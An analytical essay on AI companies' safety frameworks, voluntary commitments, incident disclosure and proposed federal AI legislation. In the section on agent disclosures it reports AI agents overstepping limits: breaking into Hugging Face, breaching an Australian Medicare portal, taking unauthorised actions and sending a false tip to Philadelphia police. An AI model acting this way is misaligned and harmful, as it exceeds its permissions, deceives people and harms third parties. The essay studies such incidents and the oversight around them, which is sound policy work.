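Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, worked as follows:

1. *Thresholds.* Anthropic names abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. For example, a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make and use biological weapons.
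2. *Tests.* Anthropic tests a model fully if it is notably more capable than the last one it tested fully, or if six months of smaller improvements have accumulated. If the company can't show that the model is well below a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it.
3. *Safeguards.* Above the weapons threshold, Anthropic must meet a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It has to block persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from most thieves.
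4. *Decisions.* The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the evidence is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body.
5. *Changes.* The same two people propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

Anthropic wrote and adopted its own safety rules, did most of the checking and enforced them. About once a year, an outside reviewer was to check whether the company had followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The chemical industry's auditors had the same limitation.

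The clearest breaches on record are small ones that Anthropic reported itself. In October 2024, it listed several lapses from the first year of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, which an outsider could hardly have discovered. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse.

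### What the scorecards measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

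The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the points awarded are just as hard to interpret. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they don't generate any. Every company got a point for reporting what its models can do, which it would want to advertise anyway. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child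 sexual exploitation.

The scores are therefore a better measure of what companies disclosed than of what they did. They also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because no one knows what the companies would have done without them.

The newest ratings, from July 2026, are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). An independent panel of experts graded nine companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The grades cover safety practices in general, not compliance with particular pledges. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they draw on public data and information from the companies. The Future of Life Institute hopes that comparing companies publicly will pressure them to improve.

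No company scored above a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

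The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model became capable enough to need ASL-3 security before that security was ready. "We will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard", it wrote. Such a pause could have been very expensive. Anthropic described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

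A footnote weakened the promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its own safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones and posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this policy with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new text sets out safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The main differences are:

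| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When must Anthropic delay a dangerous model? | Whenever the required safeguards are not ready | Only if it has a clear lead, or if all its rivals at the frontier have strong safeguards |
| What if rivals are careless? | It may lower its safeguards, as an exception | It may proceed, but must explain why; the board and the trust must approve the explanation |
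| Which threshold applies to automated AI research? | The model can replace an entry-level researcher (a higher threshold also applied) | The model can compress two years of AI progress into one |
| What must it publish about risk? | Summaries of its tests and safeguards when it releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |

Anthropic (2026) explained that tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory trials ended. The federal government had done little, and one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. The research institute RAND had described its highest standard for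 protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic openly rewrote the rule instead of defining the future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, which it said would have kept its promise on paper but undermined the policy's intent.

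Even so, many people felt deceived. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund, who were also critical at first, point out that Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was more binding than it was.

They nevertheless came to prefer that Anthropic drop the promise and give its reasons, rather than keep the promise and either pause or use the footnote. Pausing, in Anthropic's view, would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. Using the footnote would have tempted it to understate the risk it was adding. Williams and Freund had thought a real pause unlikely anyway.

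Both versions could let Anthropic go ahead if its rivals were careless and it had no clear lead. But under the old one, Anthropic would have had to openly invoke an exception to go ahead without the safeguards, which would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Under the new one, it can publish a report in which it calls the risk high and explains why it is continuing, which is much less likely to cause alarm. The reports also depend largely on Anthropic's own account. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a model could roughly double the pace of AI progress and the public version of the report also omits important information. The company or its trust decides whether those conditions apply.

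The timing of some smaller changes supports the critics. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May, the month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against employees with privileged access to the systems that handle model weights. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level researcher threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold.

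Even well-motivated revisions would cluster around the moment a company first has to apply a rule, because that is when it learns most about the rule. Models in 2023 mostly answered questions in a chat window, and a policy written for them could not have anticipated agents that act by themselves. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, kept its existing safeguards, and in April gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. By July it had revised the policy four more times, according to the version number and date on its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

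A safety framework has to be revisable, but the company doesn't have to be free to revise it alone and immediately. It could be required to announce a weaker rule months before applying it, or to get the consent of someone who does not profit from the change. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect, and it must consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need the trust's approval.

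On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, signers of a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, accused the company of undercutting its own pledges and racing to build self-improving AI despite warning that such AI could escape human control. They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the signers included supporters of faster AI development and people who want to slow it down. Two Nobel laureates and a co-founder of xAI, an Anthropic competitor, also signed.

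The February revision is good evidence that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but weaker evidence that it is less safe than other developers, some of which never promised as much. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after the institute had given Anthropic the best grade in the industry. The two judgements are compatible because that grade was only a C+. In March the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* had described a wider danger in which looser commitments speed up AI development and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen them further.

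Amodei replied in general terms that his company had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, though Anthropic alone would make that judgment.

### OpenAI and an ambiguous rule

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) presents as the most capable coding agent to date. The model reached the "high" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models at that level from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

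The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. If true, this would break California law as well as OpenAI's own promise. The law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that high cybersecurity risk did not by itself require the extra safeguards. But it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report it published with the model.

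OpenAI broke its own rule, and perhaps the law, if the Midas Project is right. Even if OpenAI is right that it broke neither, careful readers of the framework could not have known what it required until the company explained it in a report on the model in dispute. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but safety frameworks tend to let the company that wrote them decide what they mean. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, for example, left unintended ambiguities to the judgement of the company's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer.

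SB 53 could change this by giving public officials a reason to decide what a company's wording means. But a law that enforces whatever a company writes also encourages companies to commit to less, or to word their commitments more loosely. Wang and colleagues had already found the White House commitments so vague that they could not always tell what would count as keeping them. They recommend that every commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it.

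### What the companies disclosed about their agents

A safety framework is useful only if someone finds out when things go wrong. In 2026, much of what the public knew about misbehaving AI agents came from the companies that built them.

OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, but NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that the attack was much larger and more severe than the first accounts suggested. Independent researchers found other incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet. At the start of September, Anthropic revealed that it had paused some training after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

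Some of those affected by AI incidents learned of them only months later. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police criticised a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

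A delay can mean that the company's monitoring missed what its agent had done, or that the company noticed and dishonestly said nothing. Outsiders usually cannot tell which without the company's internal records.

Without the companies' disclosures, outsiders would have learned more about some of these incidents than others. A victim such as Hugging Face might find a breach of its systems but not realise that an AI agent was responsible. The false tip in Philadelphia was marked as spam, so the police would probably never have connected it with Anthropic. A company that searches its records and publishes what it finds can therefore look worse than one that does not search.

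Outside investigators can help a regulator roughly estimate how many incidents a company has left undisclosed, which the regulator can't do from the company's list alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company discloses 12 incidents, and independent researchers then find 6, only 3 of which are on the company's list. If those 6 are typical, the company has disclosed about half of its incidents, and the total is about 24. The true number is probably higher, because large incidents are more likely to be both disclosed by the company and found by researchers.

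### Restraint that the rules did not require

The rules have sometimes changed what companies do. Anthropic reports that it developed better filters against chemical and biological weapons to comply with its ASL-3 standard, and that other companies then introduced similar ones. It also promised to build an internal method for finding ways around those filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this target in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic set the target, ran the comparison and declared the result itself, but anyone can at least read the original wording and deadline.

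The companies have also held back against their commercial interests, in one case giving up sales of a finished product. An OpenAI spokesperson said in September that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Earlier in the year, Anthropic limited the release of its finished Mythos model because of the cybersecurity threats it posed, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

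On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

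The cost of this delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company much. But one morning's trading is a poor measure, and moving more than 100 people away from building models is expensive regardless of the share price.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. The legislation it wants would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. As in the earlier calculation, competition can explain the difference even if Anthropic is sincere.

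Little of this restraint seems to have come from the frameworks. Amodei described the November delay as a proactive decision, and version 3.0 had removed the old policy's references to cyber operations, the danger that led Anthropic to limit Mythos. The company paused some of its training and then delayed its next models in the same year it gave up its promise to pause. These decisions suggest its leaders take the risks seriously. But they chose when to stop and for how long, and they can resume whenever they judge they have done enough.

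## What laws have AI companies asked for, and whom would they favour?

Amodei does not think companies like his should be left to decide when to stop. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", which thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had produced four proposals for federal law between them.

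OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June 2026, just after Trump issued an executive order that relied on voluntary testing before release. Amodei wanted the order to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* on 10 June. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked, and on 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation in his second essay on pacing the frontier.

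The table compares them. Some rules depend on how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer used to train a model. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a federal body that evaluates AI models.

| | OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Anthropic's framework (June) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Amodei's principles (November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Frontier developers, with no numerical threshold | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP; further limits disputed | Frontier companies |
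| Can government block a model? | No | Yes, under several possible designs | Only through a federal judge, and only for an imminent catastrophe | Yes, including its training and internal use |
| Who evaluates? | CAISI before release; private auditors every year | An independent evaluator engaged by the developer | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | Government agencies or organisations they license |
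| Liability | Remains for severe harms, but without details | Compliance gives no immunity | State common law on liability remains | Remains, based on fault; compliance gives no immunity |
| State laws | Federal law replaces those on the same frontier risks | Federal law may replace some, if it is strong enough | Federal law replaces rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports, among others | Federal law is mainly a minimum |
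| Smaller companies | A promise to avoid unnecessary barriers | Exempt below the revenue and spending limits | Disputed | "Entirely or disproportionately" aimed at frontier companies |

Both companies define the danger narrowly. OpenAI's list consists of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's is similar. Khan points out that OpenAI's list leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, which motivate most AI regulation and impose continuing costs on anyone selling a product. Khan considers the choice defensible, because the list includes the catastrophes, but also convenient for the companies.

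Specialists worry about this kind of influence more than any other. In 2024 the researcher Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how the AI industry shapes policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Still, a law about catastrophes doesn't weaken a law about fraud unless it displaces that law, so it matters a lot what the companies want to happen to other laws.

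### The power to stop a model

Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate a frontier model before its release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Khan notes that the strength of the requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. If, for example, CAISI could finish 10 evaluations a year and companies released 25 models, 15 models could legally reach the public without a completed evaluation.

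Anthropic's framework goes further by including fines, bans on releasing further models and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. But Anthropic offers these as options for legislators, together with several ways to restrain the agency that uses them. Under one of these restraints, the agency could act only on a listed violation, not on its own assessment of the risk. The list includes a finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, but that finding would have to come from the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluator. The agency could reject an unqualified or biased evaluator, but it could not overrule a competent one who was wrong.

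The October bill turned these options into a much narrower power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes most of its conditions, and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, describes the rest in comments collected by thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. To stop a model, the government would have to get through these steps:

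1. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
2. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and the harm must exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured.
3. The Commerce Department must explain in detail why nothing less would prevent the harm, and the court gives its judgement no special weight.
4. A federal judge in Washington must agree, after considering the harm that an order would do to the developer.

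No other federal agency could suspend a model. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) adds that AI-powered fraud would not count, however large. The break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the test either, because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, published a reply that thezvi reproduces with comments. Cimino says the figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from California law and that it is probably time to re-evaluate them. But California's SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk mainly to decide what developers must plan for and disclose. A high threshold does less harm there, because a company that plans for very large disasters will probably prevent some smaller ones too. If the same threshold applied to an emergency power, the government would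 have to wait until a disaster of that size was imminent before using it.

Cimino also defends the role of the courts, because he thinks the power to halt a model is great enough to need safeguards against abuse. He wants judges to be able to act quickly, as they can with urgent chemical or workplace dangers. Thezvi replies that workplace law allows a temporary order without notifying the company, and that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take the model down first and argue about it afterwards.

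Anthropic has particular reasons to fear abuse of these powers. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "pretty reasonable", thinks someone who takes safety seriously might still limit these powers if they didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. So the clause need not be a cynical attempt to avoid regulation, but it does serve Anthropic's interests and would protect a careless developer just as well.

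Anthropic's own June framework already included a less one-sided design. In an emergency, an agency could impose a temporary order that would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A dangerous model would then be offline during the court case, and a vindictive official could stop a company for a few weeks but not for years. The October bill instead required a judge's order first.

The bill did make one significant improvement by letting a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei went much further. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an otherwise hostile article, he now wants an agency to set capability thresholds and safety requirements, and to block the training or release of any model that crosses a threshold without meeting the requirements. The danger would not have to be imminent.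 If Anthropic includes this principle in its revised bill, most of the objections to the October test will no longer apply.

### What happens to state law

California's SB 53 already regulates frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI's blueprint draws on both laws and on Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism", because Congress would copy the states' rules and then prevent them from applying their own to the same risks.

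Khan's main objection is that Congress can displace a state law on the day it passes a federal one, but the federal tests would take years to develop. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and the blueprint leaves CAISI to work out methods later with the companies it would measure. There are also not yet enough private auditors. Even definitions can take years to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had not decided which incidents companies must report.

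Suppose Congress passed the blueprint in 2027 and CAISI needed until 2030 to develop its tests. Companies could start publishing safety frameworks at once, because templates exist. But if the state laws lapsed in 2027, their penalties and audit requirements would end three years before the full federal system was working. That timing would strongly favour a company that wanted to avoid regulation, although OpenAI may not have intended it. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement was operating.

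Anthropic deals with part of this problem in its framework. It opposes preemption unless Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, and even then wants any ambiguity resolved in favour of the states. But a rigorous regime may not work until long after Congress enacts it. The framework would require developers to hire an independent evaluator within six months of enactment, though Anthropic acknowledges that there is no mature supply of evaluators.

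The October bill did not meet the framework's condition. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, says the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the bill was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state law. He concluded that it should not override any state laws by Anthropic's own June standard.

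Calvin was angriest that the bill combines preemption with a high bar for blocking a model. As he reads the bill, states could no longer suspend a model to protect their residents from an imminent catastrophe, and their courts would lose some of their general power to issue orders against companies. Only the federal government could act, and it would rarely meet the bar. He therefore thinks the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, agrees that the bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release.

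Thezvi notes that eight states suing OpenAI have already asked a court to forbid further tests of advanced models until there are adequate safeguards. If a federal law took that remedy away, OpenAI would benefit from a clause its competitor drafted.

Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the language to clarify that states keep an important role, including in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said Anthropic had offered preemption because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that does not constrain regulation somewhere. Legislators do make such trades, but a company that benefits from both sides of a trade is a poor judge of whether it is fair. Thezvi thought the trade especially bad at a time when political momentum had moved towards stricter rules.

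By the end of November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He had also publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without passing any federal rules. The October bill looks like an exception to his public statements, so it would be useful to know what Anthropic's lobbyists ask for in private.

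### Liability after compliance

The companies ask for less protection from liability than their self-interest might suggest. OpenAI's blueprint rejects a blanket exemption for severe harms, though Khan complains that it does so in a single principle and leaves Congress to turn that into a workable standard. Under Anthropic's framework, following the federal rules would give a company no immunity and no presumption in its favour under state law.

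Amodei's November version would make companies pay for harm only "when they fail to exercise reasonable care", so responsibility would depend on fault, as he says it does under existing law. A victim would therefore have to show what a careful developer would have done. If most developers follow practices that Anthropic helped to write into federal law, a court may well treat those practices as reasonable care, which could protect companies that comply even without formal immunity.

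David Sacks prefers liability to an approval system. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that Europe has already chosen strict product liability, with rules that start on 9 December 2026. An established company would find it harder to use liability against its rivals, because a company that harms nobody pays no damages. But liability has the weakness that Shavell identified, since no developer could pay for the worst accidents. Amodei's position that the law should include both is better, even though it also suits a company that expects to comply easily.

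### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In August 2026 he compared federal approval of models to the queue at an American driving-licence office, and predicted that China would win and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

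David Sacks's most specific objection is to the bill's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. As drafted, he said, the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that, by his figures, developers train today's frontier models with about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP.

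Sacks is right that a low threshold could burden small developers, but under the June framework, a company that meets the threshold is covered only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Baker Botts describes this second test as part of the framework but does not say whether the bill includes it. Sacks's objection is strong if the bill dropped the test, but if the bill kept it, he is wrong that the law would cover small start-ups.

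The difference is easy to see with three invented companies. Assume that each has trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and that outside evaluation would cost it $20 million a year:

| | Start-up | Medium-sized developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual AI revenue | $40 million | $600 million | $30 billion |
| Annual AI research spending | $100 million | $800 million | $20 billion |
| Evaluation cost as a share of revenue | 50% | 3.3% | 0.07% |
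| Covered by a 10²⁵ line alone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covered by Anthropic's June framework? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Needs continuing outside assessment under the FRONTIER Act? | No | No | Yes |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. According to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the bill requires continuing assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Companies in its middle tier need an annual audit.

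So Anthropic's framework would spare the start-up but burden the medium-sized developer more than this rival bill would. That is the most plausible version of the capture charge, because a company of this size is the most likely to become a serious competitor. But covering it could also improve safety, since a developer with $600 million in revenue can train a dangerous model. The $500 million threshold was not unusual either. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan used the same revenue threshold, and that it seems to have drawn on state laws.

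A higher compute threshold has its own risks. Companies rarely publish how much computing they used, so outsiders' estimates can be badly wrong. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Anthropic acknowledges this in its framework and suggests that legislators may later need a threshold based on what a model can do. A threshold of 10²⁷ would look generous to start-ups, but it might miss an efficiently trained model that was as dangerous as the models it covered.

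According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a critical article from South Korea, Sacks also argues that a business that adapts an above-threshold open-weight model to its own needs would "presumably" inherit all the obligations. The framework would exempt most such businesses because of their size, but it does not define whether adapting a model counts as developing one, which a sentence in the law could settle.

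Companies that release open-weight models would face a more lasting disadvantage. The framework lets an agency restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic could comply by changing its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A regulator therefore has good reason to be stricter with an open-weight model before release. The rule would then favour Anthropic's business model, though it would reflect a real difference in risk.

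The other provisions affect different companies in different ways:

| Provision | Who bears most of the burden? | What do people outside the companies want? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Medium-sized developers, relative to revenue; Anthropic already does much of it | Most want it, but Bullock wants the government to license the evaluators |
| High bar for blocking a model | The public; every covered developer benefits | Calvin, Bullock and thezvi consider it weaker than the FRONTIER Act |
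| Preemption of state safety laws | States with stricter rules; every covered developer benefits | Calvin and Bores object; business groups often want uniform rules |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Developers with the most capable models, including Anthropic | Some safety experts consider the plan too weak |
| Controls on chips and on copying models | Chinese developers and American chipmakers | Thezvi supports the three bills that Amodei names |

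Bullock's point about licences concerns a clause that was weaker in October than in June. The framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators, assign them at random in important cases and pay them from a common pool, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The October bill only required evaluators to register. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but the evaluators, like Gujarat's auditors, would still want repeat business. Cimino said that Anthropic was still considering how to prevent evaluator shopping.

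The waiting period is hard to explain as an attempt to hurt small rivals. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the company with the best internal model gains most from using it immediately, so it would lose most from a compulsory wait. The rule might suit a company that feared losing its lead, and some critics of Amodei's November essay suspected that Anthropic was asking its competitors to wait for it. But every frontier developer would have to wait, including Anthropic, so a company could not use the rule to overtake a competitor already ahead.

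The controls on China more clearly target competitors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. He also wants to block China's remote access to data centres and crack down on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. These measures would protect Anthropic from cheaper rivals. They also fit his argument that America can safely slow down only if authoritarian governments do not catch up, and an expert with no shares in Anthropic could support them for that reason.

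Hot Air makes almost the opposite complaint, that Amodei's law would bind only American companies while Chinese developers carried on. Both complaints could be true if the law protected Anthropic from American start-ups and exposed it to Chinese competition. But the more it exposed Anthropic to that competition, the less sense it would make as a plan to enrich the company.

The lenient provisions are the best evidence of self-interest. The high bar for blocking a model and the broad preemption of state law would help Anthropic, OpenAI and every other large developer and harm the public, even if they didn't hurt any small competitor. This matches the main fears of the experts in Wei's study, who worried that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some policy goals too heavily over others. Sacks has found a real problem in the compute threshold, but he mostly looks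 for rules that are too strict.

Even a strict rule may require little if the company decides what satisfies it. Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with SB 53 and keeps its more demanding Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Thezvi expects companies to do the same with compulsory risk assessments, and to game them if they want to. These assessments will do more good if someone outside the company can send back inadequate ones.

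### What the companies lobby for

A company's lobbying can show which parts of its public proposals it would give up. One example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, including a much narrower power for the state to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Anthropic told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it.

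Anthropic's objection in 2024 resembles the high bar in its October 2026 bill, because both times the company accepted duties to plan and disclose more readily than a government power to intervene early. If its lobbyists now ask for the broad blocking power that Amodei proposed in his November essay, that would be a real change of position.

OpenAI's lobbying is harder to interpret. According to amuse, the Washington Examiner reported in September that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing regulatory provisions in the FRONTIER Act. The Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). OpenAI's blueprint doesn't give its evaluator this power. But a company can support a bill's audit rules and still work to weaken its emergency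 powers, so the reported lobbying doesn't show that OpenAI now supports a power to suspend development.

The companies have also spent heavily on politics, on opposing sides. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, according to Mother Jones. In California it also spent at least $90,000 in a year to promote policies that favour data centres, which have little to do with safety. In February 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws on AI. Brockman has since co-written OpenAI's November warning about losing control of AI.

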